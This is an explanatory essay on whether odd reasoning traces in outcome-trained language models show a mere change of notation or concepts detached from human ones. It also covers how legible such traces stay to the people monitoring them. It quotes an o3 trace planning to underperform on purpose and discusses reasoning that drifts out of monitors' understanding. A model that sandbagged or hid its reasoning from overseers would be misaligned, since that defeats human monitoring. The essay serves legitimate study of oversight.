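# Do unreadable AI reasoning traces show a loss of human concepts, or only a change of notation?

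## Reasoning traces, outcome training, and what it means to share a concept

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its final answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write this text at length. Much of it reads as ordinary, if rambling, prose, but some of it has sparse grammar, mixed languages, familiar words in unfamiliar roles, or a few words repeated for no apparent purpose. There are three competing explanations for the strange text. On the notation view, the model still sorts the world into categories that people share, but uses other words or a shorthand for them. On the detachment view, training that rewards only the final answer moves the model's categories away from human ones. On the no-content view, much of the strange text expresses no thought, so it is not evidence either way about the model's concepts.

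Reasoning traces range from plain English to text that is hard to interpret. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) quotes an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, interrupting its work on an equation: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here". *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025), reprints two passages from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In one, about how to do badly at a task on purpose, o3 leaves out words that a reader can easily restore: "Provide poor model predictions maybe constant predictions." The other is made up entirely of English words, but it is hard to tell what it means, if anything: "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade."

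The answer matters because people hope that more capable models will better understand what they want. Someone who asks for a fair division or an honest summary means "fair" and "honest" as people use those words, including in cases nobody thought of beforehand. Greater capability helps only if the model keeps those concepts. If a model had replaced "honest summary" with a similar category that earned the same rewards in training, it would get better at producing the wrong thing, and its mistakes would show up mainly in unusual cases. If only the notation has changed, more capable models could still better understand what people want, but people would need a way to translate the reasoning traces.

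### Tokens, activations and the trace

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the network passes a vector of numbers through a stack of layers. An activation is that vector at one token and one layer. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that responds to an identifiable property of the input, such as the language of a sentence. When people speak of a concept inside a model, they usually mean a feature, or a group of features, that the model uses to sort cases.

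The trace matters because results within a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, only move upward from layer to layer. To bring a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write something down and read it again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long serial chain of reasoning in a Transformer must pass through the trace at some point. The paper adds that this guarantees only that the text holds information the model uses. It does not guarantee legibility, which is how far a person, or a model standing in for one, can follow the text. Shorter stretches of reasoning can stay in the activations without appearing in the trace.

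### The training stages

The open model Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of its training. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly text crawled from the web, including scientific papers. The model forms whatever concepts it has by the end of this stage from text in which people use their own concepts.

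The next stage is midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that developers use the term loosely and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialised data than pretraining, and less of it. Olmo 3's midtraining covered 100 billion tokens, including reasoning traces that Ettinger and colleagues collected by prompting two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, to produce them for tasks such as debugging a program or working back from an answer to the problem. The midtraining corpus for another model, *EngGPT2* (2026), contained only samples with a tagged reasoning trace. In experiments on synthetic reasoning tasks, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that midtraining plus reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning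 alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems, with the same total compute.

Strange text in a reasoning trace may come from midtraining rather than outcome training. A model midtrained on hundreds of millions of tokens of machine-written reasoning can pick up the habits of the models that wrote it, including odd ones, before outcome training begins. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the existing trace collections they used, which reduces this risk, but anyone who finds a peculiar word in a trace still has to work out which stage introduced it.

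In supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 learned to imitate worked examples, each with a question, a trace and an answer. Preference tuning then taught it to favour the responses of a strong model over those of a much weaker one. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and returned 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't.

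Strict outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a correct final result and does not directly reward the reasoning text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training came close to this. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration", and it rewarded the model only for answering correctly and for placing its reasoning between a pair of tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The reasoning traces also became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

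DeepSeek trained its later models on more than outcome reward. For R1, the company first collected thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning, and then added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. This reward made the traces more readable but slightly reduced performance. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) combines the outcome reward with a language-consistency reward and a penalty on length. A readable trace from either model is therefore weak evidence about what outcome reward does by itself. Even without these additions, training can affect the trace indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce the trace and the final answer, so training the answers to please a reader may alter the trace as well.

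### The group-relative update

R1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Olmo 3 all build on one algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of n traces, each ending in an answer; R1-Zero wrote 16. Every answer receives a reward r. The advantage of trace i measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

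Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Suppose 4 of 16 traces reach the right answer, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct trace gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct traces more probable and those in the incorrect traces less probable. A clipping rule limits the size of the step. Once a token's probability has moved far enough from its old value in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective. If all 16 answers are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. Ettinger and colleagues drop such groups.

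GRPO applies the same number to every token of the trace. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gives each token its own signal, but it needs a second network to estimate how well the text is going at each point. GRPO saves memory by doing without that network, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, but it assigns credit less precisely. *FIPO* (2026) describes GRPO as crediting every step equally, regardless of what each contributed to the result. The decisive line of algebra and a stray phrase three lines later both get +1.73, so training can make useless text more common.

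Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies rare successes. If only 1 of the 16 traces succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, more than double the figure in the first example. Without the division, the two advantages would be 0.94 and 0.75. Whatever wording happens to appear in a rare success on a hard question is therefore reinforced disproportionately. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Olmo 3 both omit the division, and Ettinger and colleagues explain that it overweights questions that are too easy or too hard.

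### The penalty for straying

Nothing in the advantage keeps a trace in English. An optional second term can do so. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference, and subtract a penalty that grows as the new model's token probabilities move away from the copy's. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a coefficient β sets its weight. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it for each token as

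q − log q − 1

where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the new model's. When the two models agree, q is 1 and the penalty is zero. For a token that training has made ten times likelier, q is 0.1 and the estimate comes to about 1.4. DeepSeekMath used a β of 0.04, which turns this into a penalty of roughly 0.06, small beside an advantage of 1.73. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so that earlier drift stopped counting.

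Several later recipes drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) argues that the penalty made sense when the aim was to adjust a model's behavior without changing much else, but that a model learning long reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. Olmo 3 also omits it, and its developers saw no resulting instability. DeepSeek-V3.2 varies the penalty's strength by domain, and its developers found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. In experiments with models that handle images as well as text, however, *APO* (2025) reports that training without the penalty gave better results on a reasoning benchmark but worse ones on general benchmarks, which the paper attributes to forgetting. These lower scores do not establish whether a concept has changed or the model has merely lost a skill.

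Anyone who argues that the KL penalty keeps traces near human language therefore has to specify the training recipe. The penalty also measures only token probabilities, so a model could keep its wording close to the reference model's while the words came to mean something else.

### String, convention and concept

Training could change any of three things: the string, which is the sequence of tokens on the page; the concept, which is the internal category the model uses to sort cases; or the convention that links the two.

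Suppose a model that checks algebra writes "error" wherever a step does not follow from the one before. If it starts writing "x" instead but still marks the same faulty steps, only the notation has changed. Alternatively, it might keep writing "error" but gradually reserve the word for sign mistakes. This is semantic drift, a gradual change during training in what a model uses a word to mean, and here the word has moved from one human concept to another. In a third case, the category itself changes. The model groups faulty steps with certain valid ones, because both tended to precede a wrong final answer, and labels the whole group "error". The trace still reads well, and a reader would have no reason for suspicion until the model flagged a plainly valid step.

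Korbak and colleagues raise the possibility that models might use tokens with "completely different meanings that we are unable to decode". That phrase covers two situations. A private code for familiar concepts and a vocabulary for concepts no person has would look alike on the page. The three views part ways over which layer has moved:

| View | String | Convention | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
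| Notation view | changed | changed | unchanged |
| Detachment view | changed | changed | changed |
| No-content view | changed | none for the odd passages | no evidence from the odd passages |

The notation view and the detachment view differ only in the last column, so measuring legibility can't show which is right. The two views may also be right about different passages. 1a3orn suggests that odd tokens could begin as accidents and later acquire a use. If so, the right description of a single word would change during training.

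### Testing for a human-anchored concept

The claim that a model "shares" a concept with people is too vague to check. A human-anchored concept is a category inside the model that either sorts cases as some human concept does or could be learned by a person from examples and explanation. This definition allows for categories that have no name yet. A chess player can learn a new kind of position from a coach, and nobody would call that new concept alien. With this definition, the claim has testable consequences, which the algebra checker can again illustrate.

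In one test, people label a few thousand algebra steps as valid or faulty. Researchers record the model's activations on each step, train a simple classifier to predict the human labels from those activations, and test it on new steps. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information that separates valid from faulty steps in an accessible form. The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one could compute a step's validity itself. The new steps should include unusual ones, because two categories that agree on every textbook exercise can still differ on a proof in an unfamiliar style.

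Another test works in the opposite direction, checking whether people can learn a concept from the model. Researchers pick a feature inside the model, show people examples that activate it strongly and examples that do not, perhaps with a written explanation, and ask them to sort new cases. If their sorting matches the feature's activations, people can learn the concept, whether or not any language has a word for it. The match need not be perfect, since people also disagree with one another about what counts as rude or risky. A fair benchmark is how well two people agree after being taught the same way.

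Both tests could succeed on a category that the model never uses, so the remaining test is to intervene. Researchers strengthen or weaken the feature while the model is working and observe how the model's behavior changes. If the feature is the model's concept of a faulty step, strengthening it should make the model go back and recheck, and weakening it should make the model miss real mistakes. If the only change is how often the word "error" appears, and the model checks its work as before, the researchers have found a feature for the word.

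A category that passes the intervention test and at least one of the other two can reasonably be called human-anchored, at least for the cases tested. Failure is harder to interpret. When a classifier finds no trace of "faulty step", the model may be using a different human concept that nobody thought to look for, or the same concept in a form too scattered for a simple classifier to detect. When people cannot learn a feature from examples, they may have been given a poor explanation of it. A few failed matches cannot establish that a category is detached, because detachment means that no human concept fits. Stronger evidence would be a feature that demonstrably steers the model's behaviour, that was absent before reinforcement learning began, and that several groups of people still cannot learn to apply after good explanations and ample practice.

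## The case that only the notation changes

DeepSeek-V3.2 is a good model to check for a new notation because DeepSeek penalised it for long traces, which encouraged shorter writing, and anyone can read those traces in full. In 2026, 1a3orn used them to argue that what looks like the start of a private machine language is an imitation of human shorthand.

### Shorthand in DeepSeek-V3.2's traces

1a3orn gave the model puzzles about the order of a series of events, each named after an animal. The number of such puzzles is unlimited, so the model had almost certainly not seen any particular one before. At the start of a trace, it writes mostly complete sentences, though it already drops a verb here and there. Much later, the sentences are clipped, with verbs and spaces missing. By two crude counts, forms of "to be" become rarer, and punctuation more often has no space after it, as in "1,2,3,4".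 Chinese also turns up occasionally, such as 至少 for "at least" in an English line, despite DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language.

It is easy to see these habits as the first steps towards a new language. The length penalty favours short traces, so the model packs more meaning into each token. With further training the packing gets tighter, until no person can follow it. 1a3orn pointed out that if this were happening, the model's abbreviations should save tokens. Mostly they do not:

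| Word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

A longer passage full of such abbreviations came to 92 tokens, and to 89 when 1a3orn spelled the words out and changed nothing else. Common English words already have their own tokens, so shortening them to forms like "Dg" doesn't save any, though it saves effort for people, who write letter by letter.

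Three tokens in one passage is a small difference, and 1a3orn restored the shortened words but not the missing verbs. Leaving out a word does save a token, so the length penalty may have encouraged the terse style as a whole. But the wasteful abbreviations suggest that the model adopted a style it could already produce, including the parts that don't save tokens. This is probably because GRPO can reinforce only what the model already writes, and a model trained on millions of human notes will produce note-like text long before it finds an efficient code.

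The stray Chinese is better evidence of imitation. It usually makes sense in context, but 1a3orn found a few sequences that made sense only as misspellings. One trace contains 也不知到, which is meaningless, where 也不知道 ("don't know either") would fit. The last characters of both phrases are pronounced *dào*. Many people type Chinese by spelling out a word's sound in Latin letters (pinyin) and then choosing the character, so they easily choose the wrong one. The misspelling would serve no purpose in a code designed for brevity. A language model does not type, so it presumably picked up the mistake from text that people had typed, or from another model that had learned from such text.

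After reading hundreds of traces from several open models, 1a3orn concluded that the traces always imitate human shorthand. The puzzles can support only part of that conclusion. Solving them requires little more than the concepts "before", "after" and "at least", so the model had no need to form new ones.

### Notation, jargon and drift

1a3orn also compares the models with human problem-solvers, who often invent notation but rarely invent a whole language to solve a problem that is not about language. Calculus came with new symbols, which mathematicians embed in sentences of ordinary language. Lojban, an artificial language designed to be less ambiguous than natural ones, has not featured in important scientific discoveries. Traces could also become much denser and still be in English, since a good essay by George Orwell is readable and carries far more information per sentence than a typical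 reasoning trace.

People mostly use language to communicate with others, and a notation that nobody else can read is useless for that. Under pure outcome training, only the model that wrote a trace needs to be able to read it, which weakens the comparison between people and models. Human languages also change without anyone trying to invent a new one. Usage shifts gradually, and communities that lose touch eventually stop understanding each other. 1a3orn considers this kind of drift a separate and unlikely threat, but concedes that the argument from shorthand does not address it.

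Shorthand can be unreadable even when it comes from human language. Someone's hurried notes on a phone may be entirely in English and still baffle everyone else. To a person monitoring a model's reasoning, such notes could be as useless as a private code. Unlike a private code, they are something their author could expand, and a patient reader with enough examples could learn to do the same. The notes would still express human concepts.

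A more serious objection is that the origin of a style does not establish what its words mean now. A phrase that a model learned from programmers' notes could change meaning during outcome training and still look exactly like a programmer's note. This objection barely applies to the animal puzzles, because the constraints tie each abbreviation to one animal. If "Dg" did not stand for the dog, the deductions that contain it would be wrong. In open-ended work, a reader has much less to check a word against. The main counterexample to the notation view is OpenAI's o3, whose traces seem to use familiar words in new roles.

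### Foreign words in English sentences

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, observed a simpler change of notation in OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Apollo found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, against 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Apollo reported that the non-Latin words were often coherent substitutions in otherwise English reasoning.

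If a model writes 至少 where "at least" belongs and the rest of the sentence follows correctly, it has apparently kept the concept and changed only the word. Anyone with a dictionary can restore the sentence. Such substitutions would be unsurprising in a network with features that respond to the same idea in several human languages.

However, Apollo also found the foreign words more often in degraded stretches of reasoning, where the model was repeating itself, so some of them may be symptoms of a breakdown. "Often" is also an imprecise measure of how many substitutions made sense, and a word can fit its sentence even if the model uses it slightly differently from speakers of that language.

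### The Platonic representation hypothesis

These examples show that notation can change while concepts stay the same. Expecting this in general requires a reason why a model's concepts would resist change. Two hypotheses offer one, since both hold that different learners facing the same world end up dividing it into similar concepts.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, claim that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their data, training objectives and types of input differ. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are shadows of the same reality, and better models recover more of it.

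Huh and colleagues measure similarity by checking whether two models place the same items close together. They give a vision model a set of pictures from Wikipedia, give a language model the captions, and record the activations of each. For picture i, let Aᵢ be the k pictures whose activations are most similar to its own. Let Bᵢ be the corresponding set for its caption in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

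score = mean over i of |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

A score of 1 means that the neighbours are always the same in both models. The measure works even if the models' activations have different lengths, because it compares only the lists of neighbours.

Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models. Language models with representations closer to a leading vision model's also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues suggest that each additional task rules out some ways of representing the world, that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that networks favour simple solutions.

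They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world, in which every picture or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. A common training method teaches a network to distinguish observations that occur close together from those that do not. At the optimum, the inner product of the vectors for observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

This quantity measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If each observation matches exactly one event, the probabilities are the same for pictures as for text, and both networks learn the same similarities. Real data violate this assumption because captions leave out most of what a picture contains, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture could easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The derivation is therefore weakest for abstract concepts, such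 as fairness and honesty.

The similarity they measured is also modest. The score between language and vision models reached only 0.16, which with k = 10 means an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. The expected score for unrelated models is k/(n − 1) for n pictures, or about 0.01 with 1,024 pictures. The models clearly have something in common, but most of their neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

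### Later tests of convergence

Larger networks can appear more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some similarity measures rise with the number of dimensions in the activation vectors, even for unrelated data. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects. They repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture, recalculated the best match each time, and counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results.

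Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It reduced the correlation between centred kernel alignment, a common measure of overall geometry, and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The neighbour score's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other but not on how far apart they are.

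Even this agreement depends on how fine the distinctions are. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the neighbour score between text and image models falls as the collection of pictures grows. The models nearly agree on broad classes but order the items within a class differently. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the fall is at least partly due to the collection's size. Among a thousand pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog might be any dogs. Among a million, they might all be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, so two models have to agree on much finer distinctions to get the same score. But the score fell much less for pairs of image models and pairs of text models as the collection grew, so text and image models do seem to differ in their finer distinctions.

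Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues in stronger models. *Back into Plato's Cave* finds that it levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that it continues as long as the captions are clean and informative, although text and image models still agree much less with each other than models of the same kind do. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the neighbour measure. The evidence therefore supports rough agreement on broad categories better than agreement on fine distinctions, such as the one between a human concept of an honest summary and a close substitute for it.

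### From agreement between models to agreement with people

The neighbour scores measure similarity between models, so they do not establish that either model shares its categories with people. Two models could agree because the world leads every learner to the same categories, or because both learned from material that people wrote, photographed and selected. If the second explanation is right, the models would probably resemble people too, but perhaps only as long as human data keeps shaping them. Under strict outcome training, a model no longer has to predict human text. Gröger and colleagues tested language models from the BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families, which predate today's reasoning models, so their results cannot show what such training does. Huh and colleagues themselves warn that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like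 representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Some of the evidence does involve people. Huh and colleagues took a standard map of how similar colours look to people and compared it with two other arrangements of colours, one learned from text and one from which colours occur together in images. All three were roughly the same. The paper also cites studies that found similarities between neural networks and brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if the factors that bring models closer together push them towards a representation that brains share, those factors should also bring models closer to brain data. Colour is a favourable case, however, because it has a physical basis and people's eyes work in much the same way, so agreement about colour does not imply agreement about what counts as a fair division.

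Similarity scores also can't determine what a feature represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the "disjunction problem" from the philosophy of mind. Suppose a feature responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk. It might represent dogs and respond to some foxes by mistake, or correctly represent a category that includes both. Its responses are the same either way, so measuring how they vary with another model's can't settle which it represents. The paper recommends studying what a system does with a representation in a task, as the intervention test does.

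*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations cannot converge to reality as Huh and colleagues describe it, because they describe a probability distribution over events, and a distribution is not a representation. The notation view requires only that the model's categories match human ones, regardless of why they match.

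Whether the Platonic hypothesis applies depends on how general the training is. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, and accept that a specialised system might do better with shortcuts or "effective representations detached from reality". Outcome training on mathematics and code covers far fewer tasks than predicting text from the whole web. If that makes it specialised, we can't rely on the hypothesis to predict its effects.

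### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, conjectures that most physical systems can be predicted from short summaries, that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that a wide range of learners will discover them. For example, to predict what a gearbox will do, an engineer needs the angle of each gear but not the positions of its atoms, because the atoms' individual motions have no effect further along the machine. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of his research programme, summarises this "natural abstraction hypothesis" as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions.

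Wentworth uses a criterion from probability theory instead of a similarity score. *Natural Latents* (2025), which he wrote with David Lorell, defines a concept as a summary Λ of what different parts of the world have in common. For two parts, X₁ and X₂, the summary is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
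- An observer can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

An animal's species is an example. Someone who knows that an animal is a dog learns little more about its tail by examining its teeth, and either the teeth or the tail would be enough to identify it as a dog. In practice, both conditions hold only approximately.

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may use different internal concepts. They prove that the two conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent's concept can be expressed in terms of the other's. If a model's concepts were natural latents, each would have a human translation however strange the model's vocabulary became, though people would still have to find out which word stood for which concept.

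The relevant concepts probably do not all meet the conditions. "Tree" plausibly does, but "fair" may depend on human social instincts, and therefore on an evolutionary history that a model does not share. A model can learn the concept from human text, but once training on that text stopped, nothing in the physical world would keep the concept from changing. How a learner summarises the world can also depend on its goals, because it cannot keep all the information that might matter elsewhere and has to discard what it does not need. Two systems rewarded for different things might therefore summarise the same world differently.

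The hypothesis has had little direct testing. The reviewers objected that Wentworth had run no major experiments almost two years after announcing the project, even though he regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. They also objected that his theorems concerned infinite systems, whereas real abstractions occur in finite ones. Wentworth agreed about the theorems, and replied to the objection about experiments that he was still trying to find the right definitions.

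### What the notation view predicts

If only the notation changes, replacing each odd word in an unreadable passage with a plain equivalent should still let the model reach the right answer about as often. The same translations should also work in new passages. If a word needs a different translation in every sentence, the translator is probably guessing.

The activations should show the same continuity. By the layers where the model works out the order of events, "Dg" and "dog" should have similar effects. A simple classifier that recognises a faulty step in plain traces should also recognise one in terse traces, including in unusual cases. As outcome training continues, people might find the traces harder to read while the classifier stays as accurate.

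Odd habits in reasoning traces should usually come from human writing or from the traces of earlier models. If a developer removed hurried notes from the training data and kept the same length penalty, the model should use less shorthand, or at least a different kind.

The view would be hard to defend if a word reliably affected the model's answers but people who had studied many examples still could not say what it meant or predict where the model would use it.

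## The case that outcome training detaches thought from human concepts

People who expect such words to appear usually argue more from how developers train models than from the traces themselves. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, remarked that you can tell someone has done reinforcement learning properly when the model stops speaking English in its chain of thought. This implies that English is a leftover from pretraining that enough optimisation would remove. Karpathy was talking only about language, though, and a model could stop using English but still use human concepts. The detachment view adds the claim that training would remove those concepts too.

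### Silver and Sutton on non-human thought

The best-known case for machine thought that does not follow human patterns is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton argue that systems trained on human data cannot get far beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn mainly by acting in an environment and receiving rewards from it, such as a measured heart rate or an exam result. If experts judge each action in advance instead, the agent can never discover a strategy that the experts underrate.

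Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to thought. A language model can append tokens to its own context and read them back, so in principle it is a universal computer, able to run any algorithm. They consider it "highly unlikely that human language provides the optimal instance of a universal computer", and they expect self-learning systems to find more efficient non-human languages, perhaps built on symbolic or continuous computations.

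This part of the argument is about the medium of thought. A model could reason in vectors or an invented code about the same things people reason about, just as a spreadsheet adds up prices in binary and still produces an ordinary total.

Their historical argument does concern concepts. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved on from each view by testing it against the world. A model that only imitates today's reasoning would repeat today's mistakes, so a good learner should abandon some human concepts.

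But the replacements in this history are human concepts too. Students learn quantum mechanics from examples and explanation, even if it takes them years, so it counts as human-anchored. The history would support detachment only if the next replacements were concepts that people could not learn. Silver and Sutton claim only that moving away from human modes of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

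Their example of unusual reasoning is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more while interacting with a proof checker. They describe its way of proving theorems as quite different from human mathematicians'. The checker accepts only its own formal language, so the style of proof changed without any change in notation. A person can still verify each step of such a proof but may not see the reason for taking it.

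According to *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver repeated in an April 2026 interview with WIRED that dependence on human data fundamentally limits language models. *Learning from Experience* (2026) reports that he has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a first funding round of about $1 billion.

### The argument, premise by premise

Writers who expect alien concepts from larger-scale reinforcement learning rarely set out the whole argument. It runs roughly as follows:

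1. Pretraining ties a model's thought to human text.
2. Outcome reward contains no term for what words mean.
3. Long optimisation exploits whatever the reward leaves free.
4. Therefore concepts move as well as words.

Few people dispute that a model learns many human distinctions in pretraining, since it needs them to predict what people will write next. The essay *Linguistic Imperialism in AI* argues that models use English only because developers trained them to mimic human text. Korbak and colleagues add that until recently people had either written or evaluated nearly all the data that shaped a model, including in the later stages of training. When a person scores an answer for honesty, that person's concept of honesty affects the reward. Outcome-based training of reasoning models mostly lacks this influence.

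Outcome reward depends only on the final answer, not on what the words in the trace mean. A trace that uses "lantern" for the number seven earns the same reward as one that uses "seven", provided both reach the right result. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace to the model's activations, since training shapes both only through their contribution to the answer.

The claim about long optimisation is less clear, because "exploits" can describe either selection or chance drift. Training selects for a way of writing if it gets more reward than another. When both get the same reward, there is no selection between them, and the model's writing may stay as it is or drift by chance.

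Most people who hold this view argue that outcome training selects for whatever use of tokens works best, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if that were thinking aloud in English. *Linguistic Imperialism in AI* argues that English wastes tokens on words like "the" and "so", and that a single sequence of text is a clumsy way to follow several lines of reasoning. It cites Coconut, a method from Meta that keeps the intermediate steps as vectors and does better than written reasoning on some logic tasks.

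DeepSeek-R1 performed slightly worse when DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language. The loss shows that the unrestricted style was useful. It also seems to suggest that the style was non-human, but a commenter on *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, 1a3orn's essay about shorthand, notes that human shorthand could produce the same result. If the model were copying somebody's working notes word for word, and the notes were not in full English, the language reward would still discourage them and performance would still fall.

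### Adding concepts and replacing them

The conclusion that "concepts move" has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, outcome training adds concepts that people do not have, but the model keeps using human ones. On the strong reading, the model stops using human concepts, whether or not the new ones replace them.

In the weak form of the claim, a model gains concepts that people lack but keeps the human ones, much as a radiologist learns to see patterns that her patients cannot and still knows what they mean by "pain". Someone who asked such a model for a fair division could still get one, though perhaps through reasoning that nobody could fully follow. In the strong form, the model might no longer use the concept of fairness that the person had in mind. Finding one feature inside a model that matches no human concept would support the weak form, but it would not show that any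 human concept had disappeared.

Silver and Sutton's proposals fit the weak form better. They suggest that an agent learning from experience could recognise when its behaviour causes people concern or distress, and change that behaviour. Such an agent would need to keep something close to the human concept of distress.

### A constructed example with two codes

An invented example shows how much freedom the reward leaves. A model sorts parcels, half of them fragile and half sturdy. It reads a parcel's description and writes a code, X or Y. It then sends the parcel by hand or by conveyor belt, using only the code to decide. The reward is 1 for sending a fragile parcel by hand or a sturdy one by belt, and 0 otherwise. At the start, the model writes X for fragile parcels and Y for sturdy ones, and makes no mistakes.

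| Change to the model | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| It swaps X and Y, both when writing and when reading | 1.0 |
| It swaps X and Y only when writing | 0.0 |
| It writes X for every parcel | 0.5 |
| It splits sturdy parcels by colour with a third code, and sends both kinds by belt | 1.0 |

The full swap makes no difference for a simple reason. Let c(p) be the code the model writes for parcel p, and a(k) the route it chooses on reading code k, so the parcel travels by route a(c(p)). Let s be the operation that exchanges X and Y. After the swap, the model writes s(c(p)) and responds to any code k with a(s(k)). The route is now

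a(s(s(c(p)))) = a(c(p))

because exchanging the codes twice restores them. Every parcel travels as before, so the rewards and the GRPO advantages are also the same. Reward therefore does not determine which code means "fragile".

Outcome training can still make the codes hard to change. If the model starts writing Y for fragile parcels while still reading Y as "sturdy", it sends every such parcel the wrong way. But if it already happens to treat an unused code Z as it treats X, it can gradually replace X with Z without losing reward at any point. A real vocabulary contains many near-synonyms, so a language model has many opportunities to drift in this way.

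If the model instead uses one code for both kinds of parcel, it can do no better than 0.5, whichever code it picks. The task therefore constrains the model's concepts even though it leaves the notation open. The constraint is incomplete, because a distinction that changes no decision, such as the split by colour, doesn't lower the reward. If brown sturdy parcels jammed the belt and needed a third route, the same split would raise the reward.

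### When a non-human division earns more

Now suppose the reward depends on what would happen to each parcel on the belt. The model earns 1 if it sends a parcel by hand that would break on the belt, or sends one by belt that would survive, and 0 otherwise. Of 100 parcels, the packers call 40 fragile and 60 sturdy. Because of the way this belt shakes, 30 of the fragile parcels and 10 of the sturdy ones would break on it.

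A model that sorts by the packers' concept gets 30 fragile parcels and 50 sturdy ones right, for an average reward of 0.80. A model that sorts by what breaks on the belt earns 1.00. Training favours the second way of sorting if the model ever finds it. Only 20 parcels change code, and the model doesn't need a new symbol. If it had been writing "fragile" instead of X, its traces would look normal even though the concept behind the word had changed.

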